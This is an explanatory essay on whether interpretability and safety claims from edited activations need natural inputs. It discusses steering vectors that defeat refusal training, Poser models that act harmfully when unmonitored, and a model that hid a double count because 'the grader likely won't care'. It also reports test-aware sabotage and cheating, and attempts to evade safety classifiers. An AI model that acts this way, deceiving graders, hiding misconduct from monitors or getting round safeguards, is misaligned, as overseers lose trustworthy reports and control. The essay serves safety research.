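Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models that contained planted pathways. On the he/she task with visible pathways, between 81% and 100% of its successes got most of their margin from the pathways. In GPT-2, these searches changed the answer in about 90% of cases. Wu and colleagues had dismissed the original MLP direction because it rarely changed the answer, but a direction that often changes the answer can still rely on a hidden pathway if the pathway is strong enough. On the is/are task, the share of successes that relied mainly on the pathways was at most 7% in GPT-2 and between 47% and 76% in Qwen, so it depends heavily on the task and model.

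One remedy is to train DAS to produce natural activations as well as the right answers. Grant and colleagues use a counterfactual-latent loss, which compares each edited activation $\hat h$ with a natural target $h_{\text{CL}}$:

$$\tfrac12\lVert \hat h-h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2-\tfrac12\cos(\hat h,h_{\text{CL}}).$$

The target is the average activation over inputs that have the values the exchange should produce. In the addition example from the start, the exchange should leave a stored sum of 2 and a last number of 2, so suitable inputs include 1 + 1 + 2 and 0 + 2 + 2.

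In a seven-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this loss brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without making DAS less accurate. In an artificial classification task, Grant and colleagues applied the loss only to the directions that affect the answer. The earth mover's distance in these directions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, accuracy stayed above 99%, and the learned directions worked better on classes left out of DAS training. But the loss measures closeness at the edited site, and Liu and Chen found that distance there fails to identify edits that succeed through the wrong mechanism. Grant and colleagues also warn that a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive.

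Liu and Chen instead penalise unnatural activations in the later layers. In GPT-2, on the he/she task with visible pathways, at least 98.5% of DAS successes relied mainly on the pathways without the penalty, and under 5% did with it. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

The penalty didn't help when DAS had no genuine direction to find. Liu and Chen tested this with restricted DAS, which is barred from using the main directions of natural variation or the direction DAS finds in the unmodified model. The penalty made restricted DAS succeed less often, but 92% to 100% of the remaining successes relied mainly on planted pathways. They have tried the penalty only in GPT-2.

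### How often this happens in unmodified models

The planted pathways show what a test can detect, but not how common such pathways are. To estimate how common they are, Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to unmodified models and counted the successes that lost more than one typical natural margin. For full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes lost that much in any model or task.

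Restricted DAS gave a different result in one model. In Pythia-6.9B, with only one main direction and the usual DAS direction excluded, it succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and none of these successes exceeded the threshold. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes (about 32%) on the is/are task exceeded it, as did 47 of 155 (about 30%) with four main directions excluded. On the he/she task, the shares were 14% and 12%. Restricted DAS rarely succeeded in Qwen, so these percentages come from few cases.

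All the suspicious cases in Qwen came from edits to the last token and involved normally active neurons that had moved outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call them candidates because, without a planted pathway to switch off, they can't confirm that the model used the wrong mechanism. Clamping may also overstate the effect if later layers react to the clamping. By the local-PCA measure, the edited states were 2.5 to 7 times as far from natural states as full patches at the same site. Distance would have given some warning here, but full patches copy natural activations, so an edited state can easily be farther from natural states than they are.

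The low rates for standard edits are reassuring only about pathways that the test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for visible pathways, but at most 2.6% for in-range ones. If standard edits often worked through unusual combinations of normal values, this check would almost certainly have missed them. It also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it can't detect a pathway that runs through attention or ends at another position. For the two largest models, Liu and Chen checked only every second layer after the edit.

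### What closeness at one site can establish

Liu and Chen measured distances to natural states but didn't check whether the model gives the same answer on the nearby inputs. The proposed standard requires both. Checking the answer doesn't solve the problem, as the small network of Grant and colleagues shows. Suppose a researcher allows a distance of 0.9. A1 is 0.87 from patched B1, and the unedited network answers A to it, so A1 meets both conditions and confirms the finding. But the patched network reached that answer through $u_3$, which A1 doesn't activate. The unpatched B1 is also 0.87 from patched B1, and the network answers B to it, so the researcher could equally well have found an input that refutes the finding.

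A much smaller tolerance would help in principle. The later layers compute continuous functions, so if two runs agree closely enough at every position those layers use as input, the later activations must also agree closely. The tolerance needed depends on how far natural states are from activating a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen set their limits between 0.05 and 0.8 standard deviations above the highest natural value, but nobody knows this margin in an unmodified model. The matches researchers have found for steered states are also far too loose for this argument to apply.

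Even when the activation at one site matches exactly, the rest of the run can still differ, as in the Louvre example. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that activation patching mixes a component's own effect with its interactions with other components. In GPT-2's circuit for the task with Mary and John, these interactions make some components look more important than they are and hide others completely. A prompt that reproduces the edited activation can therefore still produce a different effect.

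Comparing the later layers too would catch some of these failures. After the three units, patched B2 has the same values as A1, whereas patched B1 is 0.56 from the closest A state and only 0.5 from the B states. In a language model, the researcher would record the later activations in the edited run and on the matching prompt, and check whether the same neurons produce the effect in both. Unusual combinations of normal values could still pass this check, as they did in Liu and Chen's experiments, but a pathway that is inactive on the matching prompt would be easy to see.

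## Whether claims about a model's mechanisms need natural inputs

A matching prompt is hard to find, and it can confirm a finding for the wrong reason. Researchers should only have to look for one if their claim depends on it. The argument that it does runs as follows:

1. A claim about a mechanism describes what the model computes on ordinary inputs.
2. The evidence comes from an edited state that ordinary inputs may never produce.
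3. The model may behave differently in that state than in ordinary ones.
4. A researcher who makes such a claim should therefore confirm it on a real input.

Mishra and colleagues warn that mechanistic conclusions drawn from steering may reflect unnatural states rather than computations that ordinary prompts can cause.

### Which claims the argument covers

The argument doesn't apply to claims about control. If a company ships a chat model with a steering vector built in, every user talks to the steered model, so the company needs to know how that model behaves, whether or not a prompt could have put the unedited model into the same state. Claims about encoding do need natural inputs, such as malicious and harmless texts, but these don't have to reproduce an edited state.

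Some claims about mechanism concern only what a model can do with a state. When Shih and colleagues changed the stored sign in a model that tracks a sequence of moves, the model applied the next move to the new value. This shows that later layers can use such a value, however it got there. The claim that the model relies on the stored sign when nobody intervenes is stronger, and the argument for requiring natural inputs does apply to it.

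Taken literally, the premise about unnatural states is too broad, because it would cover almost every edit, however small. It has to mean that the edited state differs enough from natural ones to change how later layers respond, and nobody has a reliable measure of that.

Planted pathways show that a model can reach the expected answer by an unusual route, but not that ordinary models often do. Natural inputs raise a similar worry, since a mechanism that operates on Wikipedia articles may not operate on computer code. Researchers usually respond by testing more kinds of text and reporting which ones they used. Results from edited states need more caution, because an edit may activate a pathway that no text activates.

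Even if all the premises hold, they show only that some of the evidence has to come from ordinary runs, not that it has to come from an input that reproduces the edited state. For a persona vector, a researcher could collect real conversations in which the unedited model became malicious and check whether its activations moved along the vector before the malicious reply. The researcher could then replace the value along that direction with the value from a similar but harmless conversation and see whether the malice disappears. This replacement is also an edit, but it uses a value from a real conversation and tests a run that was already malicious. It would provide more evidence about the model's ordinary mechanism than a prompt that happens to match the steered state.

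### Changing one activation and changing the whole prompt

Researchers intervene on activations because they want to change one thing at a time. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of patching one component's activation from a run on "The managers" into a run on "The manager". If the model's preference moves from "is" to "are", the copied activation must have caused the shift, because nothing else has changed. A new prompt usually changes the topic, wording and length along with the activation. If a conversation about revenge leads to malicious advice, any of these could be the reason.

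This is a good reason not to replace interventions with natural prompts, but edits isolate causes less cleanly than they seem to. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that infinitely many vectors affect behaviour equivalently, because the output is insensitive to many directions. Natural inputs can help. In the small copying network, two different exchanges gave the same output, and only the natural activations showed that one relied on a unit that is normally zero.

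Interventions also systematically miss causes when several are each sufficient for the same effect, as Mueller points out. If two attention heads each provide enough information for the model to choose "are", disabling only one leaves the answer unchanged, and a researcher might conclude that neither matters. Changing the noun in the input from plural to singular removes that information from both heads.

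The proposed standard has to check the model's behaviour as well as its internal state because, as Mueller also points out, if A causes B and B causes C, A may not cause C. In Mueller's example, taken from Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but it would be odd to say that the hiker survived because of the boulder. Similarly, suppose that a request for a villain's dialogue raises a malice score inside the model, and that raising this score by hand makes the model give malicious advice. It doesn't follow that the request leads to malicious advice, because the request may also make the model treat the conversation as fiction. To find out, the researcher has to run the unedited model on the request and check its output.

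A match can also be too close to be informative, as when the full patch in the Louvre example matches its own source text. The researcher can avoid this by choosing a new text that shares only the content in question. If the site stores the city, "The Eiffel Tower is in" should produce a similar activation in the directions thought to hold the city, but not elsewhere. Mueller similarly recommends testing interpretability findings on held-out data that differ from the original data in controlled ways.

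If claims strictly required a matching natural input, researchers would also have to give up true claims whenever their search methods were too weak to find one. When a search finds no match, it would be fairer to call the claim unconfirmed and report how well the search did on known targets.

### Stimulation experiments in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have learned a great deal from unnatural interventions. With optogenetics, they make chosen neurons sensitive to light and then use light to switch them on or off. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, write that such tools have shifted research towards causal experiments. *The BRAIN Initiative*, a plan for a large US research programme, explains that observing natural activity suggests hypotheses about what the activity does, but testing them requires changing it. If neuroscientists don't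 have to reproduce each stimulated state naturally, it may seem unreasonable to ask this of people who study language models.

Neuroscientists have the same worry about their own experiments. *Spatiotemporally precise optogenetic activation of sensory neurons in freely walking Drosophila* describes a method for stimulating sensory neurons in fruit flies with brief pulses of light. The paper warns that these pulses are unlikely to mimic natural activity, so researchers should be careful when relating the results to natural behaviour, but it also says that responses to the pulses can reveal a lot about what neurons do. A similar distinction applies to models, between what a model can do with a state and what it ordinarily does.

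The effect of stimulation also depends on what the brain is doing at the time. According to *A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior*, the effects can fade over repeated trials or even reverse when the animal's behavioural state changes. The paper therefore recommends timing each intervention to fit the ongoing activity. Shih and colleagues may have met a similar problem when a natural activation they copied into a run with scrambled examples had almost no effect.

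Unnatural stimulation can nevertheless lead to natural activity. *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity* reports this for stimulation of neurons that had been active during learning. It also presents a network model in which regular pulses to some neurons don't make the whole network pulse regularly, because the other neurons compensate. Heyman and Vandeputte found a weaker recovery in Llama-3.2-3B when they compared steering towards sycophancy with an instruction to be sycophantic. They again used their relative error, where a value of 1 is no better than no steering. Vectors added at a single layer had an error above 1 at that layer but below 1 in later layers, so the later states were somewhat closer to the prompted ones than they would have been without steering, though still far from matching them.

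Some neuroscientists want interventions that stay within natural patterns of activity. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* calls this an emerging challenge, while *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations* suggests going further. Natural activity also moves through its usual states in particular directions, so stimulation could produce a normal state that doesn't normally follow the one before it. A patched activation has the same problem when it comes from a real text but doesn't fit the words around it.

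The comparison supports using unnatural interventions, but researchers still need to check them against natural states. In the fruit fly paper, the obstacles are practical, since recording natural activity in full takes extensive experiments and current tools can't recreate it across many different neurons. Someone who has a language model's weights can record every activation on any text and copy it into another run. Finding a text that matches a particular edited state is still hard, but it is easy to measure the activations ordinary texts produce at the same site.

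### Making the edit more natural instead

Several methods try to reduce the problem without searching for a prompt. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, starts from a hypothesis about what information each part of the model uses. It then replaces activations with ones from other real inputs that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. For example, if a site encodes only the city a landmark is in, replacing its activation for the Louvre with the one for the Eiffel Tower shouldn't affect performance. The more of the model's performance survives these replacements, the better supported the hypothesis is. This is a demanding test of whether the information the hypothesis leaves out matters, and every replacement activation comes from a real input. But the edited run still combines activations from different texts. A drop in performance may come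 from a clash between them, and an unchanged average can hide errors that cancel out.

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, instead correct the edited activation. They trained a diffusion model on one billion activations from web text. To correct a steered activation $\tilde h$, they first rescale it and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$ in equal parts:

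$$z=\tfrac12\tilde h+\tfrac12\epsilon .$$

The diffusion model then removes the noise in 20 steps, which should produce a more typical activation that keeps the meaning of the edit. For Llama-3.2-1B, the largest diffusion model generated fairly realistic activations from pure noise. Their Fréchet distance from real activations, which compares averages and covariances, was 0.53, compared with 0.22 between two sets of real activations and 1.99 for sparse-autoencoder reconstructions.

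With persona vectors, the correction produced stronger traits at the same level of fluency, which suggests that unnatural activations cause part of the damage from strong steering. But in the examples Luo and colleagues print for the "evil" vector, the answers were badly written with or without the correction, scoring only 34 out of 100 for fluency.

The diffusion model's main weakness for validation is that it processes one token at a time and ignores the surrounding text. An activation that is normal in a horror story could therefore pass as normal after a question about careers. The noise may also remove part of the edit the researcher wanted to study. The method doesn't return a text, so nobody can check the finding by running the unedited model on one.

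*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* edits a model's activations along a curve fitted through natural ones. For questions about weekdays, the researchers fitted the curve through the average activations for the seven correct answers. The outputs' total departure from natural ones was 0.34 when the edits followed the curve and 0.93 when they followed a straight line. Across four tasks, covering weekdays, months, letters and ages, following the curve reduced this departure by a factor of 2.8 on average.

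They also ran the experiment in reverse by searching for activations that would make the outputs change in the natural way. For weekdays, these activations followed the original curve better than a straight line did ($R^2$ of 0.77 versus 0.42). They restricted the search to 32 of the main directions in which natural activations vary, which probably helped the activations follow the curve.

This is good evidence that the shape of the natural states matters for the output. But the researchers knew the order of the days in advance, and nobody has such an order for malice or refusal. They also write that all their experiments change the output directly, and that they have not yet edited a computation's intermediate values. The results therefore don't show how the model computes which day comes four days after Monday.

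The edits that Heyman and Vandeputte trained to imitate prompts come closest to the proposed standard, because they use a real prompt's activations as the target. Their most accurate version changes every layer, with a strength that depends on the token. In the sycophancy test, it matched the prompted run from layer 10 onwards with clearly lower error than a different natural instruction to be sycophantic did. The steered and prompted runs contained the same answer, which the model had written under the instruction, so the test didn't cover what happens when the steered model writes freely.

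Such a close match supports the claim that the instruction acts mainly along the directions the edit uses. Because the method can fail, as it did for several instructions about format, its successes are more convincing.

### Reading activations in plain language

Natural language autoencoders show how much a researcher can check with ordinary inputs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variance. Training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than true descriptions, and the descriptions often contain false details, such as the title of a historical source that the text never mentions.

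The team used the descriptions to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, it answered in Russian after a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggests that the word didn't cause the switch. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

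None of these checks edited an activation. Swapping one word changes the prompt very little, so it avoids most of the usual problem with new prompts. The swap shows that the word "vodka" wasn't necessary for the Russian reply, and the training data give a plausible origin for the behaviour. Together, the checks strongly support the claim that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker before it replied, but they don't directly test whether this representation caused the reply.

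In another case, the user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model gave the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that it had computed the answer beforehand and used that instead of the tool's result. To check this, the researchers used attribution graphs, which estimate from gradients how much each internal feature contributes to an answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model processed the problem, and it contributed more than the tool's result. Gradients describe the effects of very small changes to a natural state, so this check doesn't depend on how the model behaves far from natural states, but it can miss the effects of larger changes.

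The same team also edited activations in Opus 4.6. They asked the model for an odd number, but a line of code in the system prompt rewarded even numbers, and the model almost always gave an even one. They took descriptions of the activation at the end of that line, changed "reward" to "penalty", and rebuilt the activation from both the original and edited descriptions. Adding the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's own activation produced more odd answers than adding a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward rather than directly promoting odd answers.

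This finding would be easy to test by the proposed standard, because the hypothesis already implies which text should produce the state, so no search is necessary. The researchers could change the code so that even numbers lose points, run the unedited model on it, and compare the activation with the edited activation at the same place. If the two were close and the model answered with an odd number, the finding would no longer depend on the edit.

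An activation is harder to interpret when a search has designed it to produce a particular description. In *LATENTQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a decoder to answer questions about a model's activations. In one example, a user tells the model to be a pirate and asks what colour the sky is. The decoder receives the activations and learns to answer that the model's goal is to sail the seven seas. Researchers can also use the decoder in reverse. They choose an answer, calculate how to change the activation to make that answer more likely, and repeat this until the decoder gives it.

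An informal experiment with a similar decoder for the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model found two vectors that each led the decoder to assign a probability above 99% to the model thinking about birds. When the experimenter added the first vector and asked for five animals, the model listed five birds. The search for the second vector also penalised changes to the model's final-layer activations on neutral prompts. With this vector, the model listed a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion. The contrast persisted over three attempts, but results for other concepts were much less consistent.

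The second vector shows that the decoder can report a concept that has no visible effect on the model's answer. It doesn't show that the decoder is unreliable on ordinary text, since there may be no text that produces a vector like this one. The two models also received different inputs. The decoder read the vector by itself, while Gemma received a much longer version added to its normal activations.

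The first vector is no better evidence of how the model represents birds. It was nearly perpendicular to a vector built from contrasting prompts about birds, and the same was true of the vectors for other concepts. A researcher would have to look at the model's unedited activations on texts about birds to find out which of these directions, if any, it ordinarily uses.

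## Whether claims about a model's safety need natural inputs

Researchers use edited activations to argue either that someone can get a model to do harm or that nobody can. Whether they need a natural input depends on which safety claim they are making.

### Harmful states that no prompt reaches

The internal states that a tester considers, edited or not, include all those that some input produces. A state here means the activations at every position of a layer, because the later layers use all of them. If none of the states considered leads the model to do harm, then no input produces a state that does. If some of them do lead to harm, there may still be no input that produces any of those harmful states.

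Write $S$ for the large circle, $R$ for the reachable states and $H$ for the harmful ones. Then

$$R\subseteq S \ \text{ and } \ S\cap H=\varnothing \;\Rightarrow\; R\cap H=\varnothing ,$$

but a harmful state somewhere in $S$ doesn't imply that there is one in $R$.

Suppose that $S$ contains states 1 to 6, and that inputs can produce only states 1 to 3. If the model does harm only in state 5, a tester who edits activations will find harm that no input can cause. If the model is harmless in all six states, the tester can conclude that no input leads to harm, without knowing which states inputs can produce. Bau and colleagues used the same logic to show what an image generator couldn't make.

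A claim that a model is safe can be supported without a natural input, unlike a claim that prompts can cause harm. But the tester has to choose a set of internal states that contains every state a prompt can produce, then rule out harm throughout that set. Both conditions are hard to meet. An activation space has too many states to check one by one, so testers search for harmful ones instead. How strongly a failed search supports safety depends on how well the same method finds harmful states that are known to exist. A smaller set is easier to search but more likely to leave out a state that a prompt can produce.

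### Reporting prompts and steering separately

Mishra and colleagues want safety benchmarks to report separately how often prompts get past a model's safeguards and how often edits to its activations do. They tested a version of Llama-3-8B that had undergone latent adversarial training, which is meant to harden a model against changes to its activations. The model produced harmful answers in 0% of cases under one prompt-based attack and in 91% when its activations were steered. A single score for how easy the model is to break would hide that difference.

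The 0% covers only one attack, and another prompt might succeed. Prompts could also succeed more often than steering, because testing one steering vector is not an exhaustive search either. In the smallest Gemma model that Mishra and colleagues tested, the prompt-side attack worked in 99.3% of cases and steering in 99.0%, a negligible difference. Both rates probably include some harmless answers, since the team again judged success by set phrases.

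A high steering rate is still a useful warning to the developer of a closed model. It shows that the model can write the harmful answer even after training, so its safety depends on users not finding a prompt that elicits it. Such a prompt wouldn't have to reproduce the steered state. The developer has a reason to search harder for prompts, but hasn't yet found a weakness that users can exploit.

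Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can edit its activations to create states that no text produces, so steering demonstrates a vulnerability in that model directly. The same holds for an employee with access to a closed model, or a thief who has copied it. The relevant states are those that a particular attacker can bring about, which for a user of a chat service are only the ones that text produces. People with the weights can also retrain the model, so even a low success rate for steering would not show that an open model is safe against them.

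Attackers who can edit a model's activations can succeed much more often than those who can only send it inputs. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes vectors that were each trained on one request to stop a model from refusing. The best vector for Gemma-2-2B got harmful answers to 96.9% of the requests in a standard test set. A vector for Llama-3.1-8B reached 93.1%, compared with 30.0% for a simple attack that did not edit the activations. The 93.1% figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to release the Llama model's weights. The 30.0% figure is more relevant if a company offers the model only as a chat service, although a determined attacker would probably exceed it.

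### Situations that testers cannot construct

Safety claims are hard to test with natural inputs because a dangerous input may exist that no tester can write. Ordinary adversarial training looks for inputs on which a model misbehaves, trains the model to behave well on them, and repeats. This can't help with a model that behaves well until its prompt contains the prime factors of a number too large for its testers to factor, because the testers can't write that prompt even though they can describe it.

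Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed relaxing the task, and Evan Hubinger developed the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). The adversary no longer has to produce an input. It can offer a pseudo-input, which is a description of a possible situation, such as "the prompt contains the factors of this number". An overseer then estimates how the model would behave if the description were true. In Hubinger's version, the penalty for a pseudo-input $\alpha$ is roughly

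$$P(\alpha \text{ arises in use})\times P(\text{unacceptable behaviour}\mid \alpha).$$

If the overseer estimates a 1% chance that the factors occur and a 50% chance that the model misbehaves if they do, the penalty is their product, 0.005. The adversary looks for descriptions that make the penalty large, and training changes the model to reduce it. A situation that can't arise adds nothing to the penalty, however badly the model would behave in it. The chance of misbehaviour is hard to estimate because nobody can run the model on a description, so the overseer would need some way to predict the model's behaviour from its internals.

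Latent adversarial training is a simpler version that researchers can already carry out. It replaces the description with a vector $\delta$ and adds this to the activation $h_\theta(x)$ of an ordinary training prompt:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\; L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta)\big).$$

Here $g_\theta$ is the rest of the model, and the loss $L$ is high when the output is bad. For each prompt, the method uses gradients to look for the most harmful change no longer than $\epsilon$, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model behaves well despite it. The reasoning is that an unknown trigger has to act through the activations. If training makes the model safe against every change no longer than $\epsilon$, the model is also safe against the trigger's change, provided that change is within the same limit.

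Results for latent adversarial training are encouraging but mixed so far. Stephen Casper and colleagues found in 2024 that it usually protected models better than ordinary adversarial training against kinds of attack left out of training, and usually did less damage to performance on ordinary data. In the same year, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues used a version aimed at particular harmful behaviours to remove planted triggers from language models without knowing what the triggers were. However, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) reported that a model trained this way resisted refusal vectors taken from other models, but was more vulnerable than models with other kinds of safety training to vectors computed from its own activations. The 91% success rate of steering also shows that this training can leave many harmful states reachable by editing the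 model's activations.

Testers can also use an edit in place of an unknown input without retraining the model. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* tries this on Poser, a test set by Joshua Clymer and colleagues in which an AI agent chooses between a harmless action and a harmful one that serves its own goals. Half of Poser's 24 models always choose the harmless action, while the other half choose the harmful one whenever the prompt implies that nobody is monitoring them. The tester may use only prompts on which both kinds of model behave well.

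The study trained a vector on a single prompt that mentioned monitoring, using one of the models with hidden bad behaviour. Adding the best vector made the model choose the harmful action on 93.4% of the prompts where it had behaved well. Subtracting it made the model choose the harmless action on 83.4% of the prompts where it had behaved badly. In this case the experimenter has the dangerous inputs and can check the vector against natural inputs that were not used to train it.

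The second percentage is better evidence than the first. Subtracting the vector stopped harm that the unedited model does on some prompts, whereas adding it might make any model choose the harmful action, because the vector was trained to produce that choice. Showing that the method can distinguish harmful models from harmless ones would require training vectors in the same way on the harmless models and finding that they fail to produce the harmful action. Without that comparison, nobody knows how often the method would wrongly identify a safe model as harmful.

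### What it costs to cover unreachable states

Training a model to be safe in every state within some distance of a given activation means training it on many states that never occur. Suppose an unknown trigger would move an activation with 2,048 entries by 12 units. Raising the distance limit from $\epsilon=5$ to 12 would include the resulting state, but it would also multiply the volume of the covered region by $(12/5)^{2048}$, or about $10^{778}$. Almost all of that extra volume is unreachable, because the reachable states are isolated points.

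Training a model to behave safely when its activations are perturbed can conflict with good behaviour in other states. Suppose that, along one direction, a harmless request that the model should answer produces an activation of 0, and a dangerous request that it should refuse produces 10. If training perturbs activations by up to 4, the model must answer between −4 and 4 and refuse between 6 and 14, and it can do both. If the limit is 6, the model must answer up to 6 and refuse from 4 upwards, so it has to get some states between 4 and 6 wrong. If no prompt produces a value between 4 and 6, this conflict is an artefact of the training method. It can still make the model refuse harmless requests, because the model might resolve the conflict by moving its refusal boundary towards 0.

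Casper and colleagues' results suggest that the performance loss on ordinary data can be small when the edits to activations are kept small. Hubinger's penalty would in theory avoid this loss entirely, because it gives no weight to situations that can't arise. But applying it to activations would require estimating how likely each edited state is to occur, and searches for prompts that reproduce those states are still too weak to settle that.

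How much of this robustness is wasted also depends on who has access to the model. Protection against internal states that no text produces is useful only as a safety margin for a chat service, but an attacker would use those states against an open model.

### Steering a model away from the belief that it is being tested

Safety tests are much less informative if the model behaves differently when it recognises them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on such tests to argue that severe misalignment is unlikely to pervade Claude models undetected. One limitation it lists is that the models may be aware of being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

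Asking a model whether it noticed the test doesn't solve the problem, because models often don't mention that they noticed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report that accompanied the model, describes an expense-auditing task with no mention of grading in the prompt. An early version of the model noticed that it might count one receipt twice and wrote that it would note the overlap. At the same tokens, a natural language autoencoder, the tool that puts activations into words, produced "the grader likely won't care". The model then gave the double-counted total in its final answer without noting the overlap.

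Awareness of being tested doesn't always lead to worse behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a long simulated conversation with a user who had become dependent on the model. The readouts described the exchange as a graded exercise, but the model handled it well and kept directing the user to friends and a therapist. In other transcripts, the readouts suggested that an early version of the model believed it was being tested on whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway. Most of the transcripts came from a pool that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so they don't show how common these behaviours are.

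Steering is one way to measure the effect. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic first looks in the activations for awareness that the model hasn't put into words, then suppresses those representations and examines the consequences. Anthropic included such a study in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview and again in its June card for Mythos 5. For the June card, Anthropic also steered against the model's awareness of graders, which changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. Anthropic found less of this awareness in deployment than in training, so the edit should bring the model closer to ordinary use in at least one respect.

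Mishra and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that an earlier model, Claude 4.5, gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests, but had a misalignment rate of 8% in one trial when one steering vector suppressed its awareness of being tested. The model may behave worse when it thinks nobody is testing it, or the vector may have damaged its judgement.

A comparison with random vectors of the same length would rule out some kinds of damage, but not the most worrying one, a loss of caution. Test scenarios usually involve higher stakes than ordinary requests, so a vector built from the difference between the two may contain "this is dangerous" along with "this is a test". Subtracting it would then remove some of the model's caution. A random vector wouldn't do that, so the comparison could make the steering result look more convincing than it is.

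The tester wants to know how the model behaves in real, high-stakes situations that it takes to be real. Applying one or two steering vectors to some test prompts doesn't produce every internal state that could arise in those situations, so good behaviour under steering doesn't guarantee good behaviour in them. Bad behaviour under steering may come from states that never arise naturally. The argument with the two circles therefore doesn't help in either direction. The experiment is informative only if the steered states resemble the natural ones, so this is one of the safety claims that most needs a natural input.

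### What realistic prompts would add

In Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, the UK government's AI Security Institute reports using new methods to make its environments realistic when testing whether the model would undermine AI safety research. Opus 5 never undermined the research unprompted, though in 9.8% of runs it mentioned that it might be in a test. A second test checked whether it would carry on with sabotage. It actively did so in 2 of 1,482 runs, and it mentioned that it might be in a test in 2.8% of runs.

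These runs involve no edit, so nobody has to argue that the model's state was natural. But their realism is limited. When the institute showed Opus 5 real deployment data paired with a synthetic imitation, the model picked out the real data 95% of the time, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 72% for the older Opus 4.7. Models that can tell the difference when asked may not notice it unasked. But the institute warns that models may act on what they notice without mentioning it, so good results may not carry over to deployment.

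A small experiment shows that changing the prompt can reveal an effect of awareness without steering. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one environment and took a few days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The line may also have worked as a hint that cheating was unwelcome. Still, anyone could type either prompt, so the change in behaviour doesn't depend on an artificial state.

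Steering and realistic prompts would be most useful together. A tester could steer against awareness in an artificial scenario, then rewrite the scenario until the readouts no longer show awareness and run the unedited model on it. The tester could compare the activations of the two runs as well as the behaviour:

| Steered run of the artificial test | Unedited run of the realistic version | Likely explanation |
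|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | The model behaves badly when it doesn't suspect a test |
| Harmful | Harmless | The vector removed caution as well as awareness, or the rewriting removed the temptation |
| Harmless | Harmful | The vector missed part of what the model uses to recognise tests |
| Harmless | Harmless | Awareness wasn't holding back harmful behaviour in this scenario |

In the first case, the finding would no longer depend on the edit, whether or not the activations matched closely. Closeness would matter more in the second case, because if the steered run differed greatly from the realistic one in directions unrelated to awareness, damage from the vector would be the better explanation.

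Such comparisons are becoming more urgent. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the card for Mythos 5.2 reports that 43% of the transcripts from its automated safety audit scored 6 or more out of 10 for awareness of being tested, up from 32% for Opus 5. The card defines a score of 6 as meaning that the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice. But cheema finds almost no estimate in the card of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

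Some scenarios may be impossible to make realistic. A chance to sabotage a laboratory's research is rare in ordinary use, and a capable model might suspect a test because so much is at stake. Editing the model's internal state to suppress that suspicion then works like a pseudo-input, standing in for a situation that testers can describe but can't stage convincingly. This gives weaker evidence than a convincing unedited run would, but such a run may not be available for comparison.

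Records of real use can provide some evidence from natural inputs. Anthropic monitored internal use of Opus 5 and found occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. All of these attempts occurred during real tasks, with unedited activations. These records can't show what the model would do with an opportunity that hasn't come up yet, and the rate excludes any attempts that the monitoring missed.
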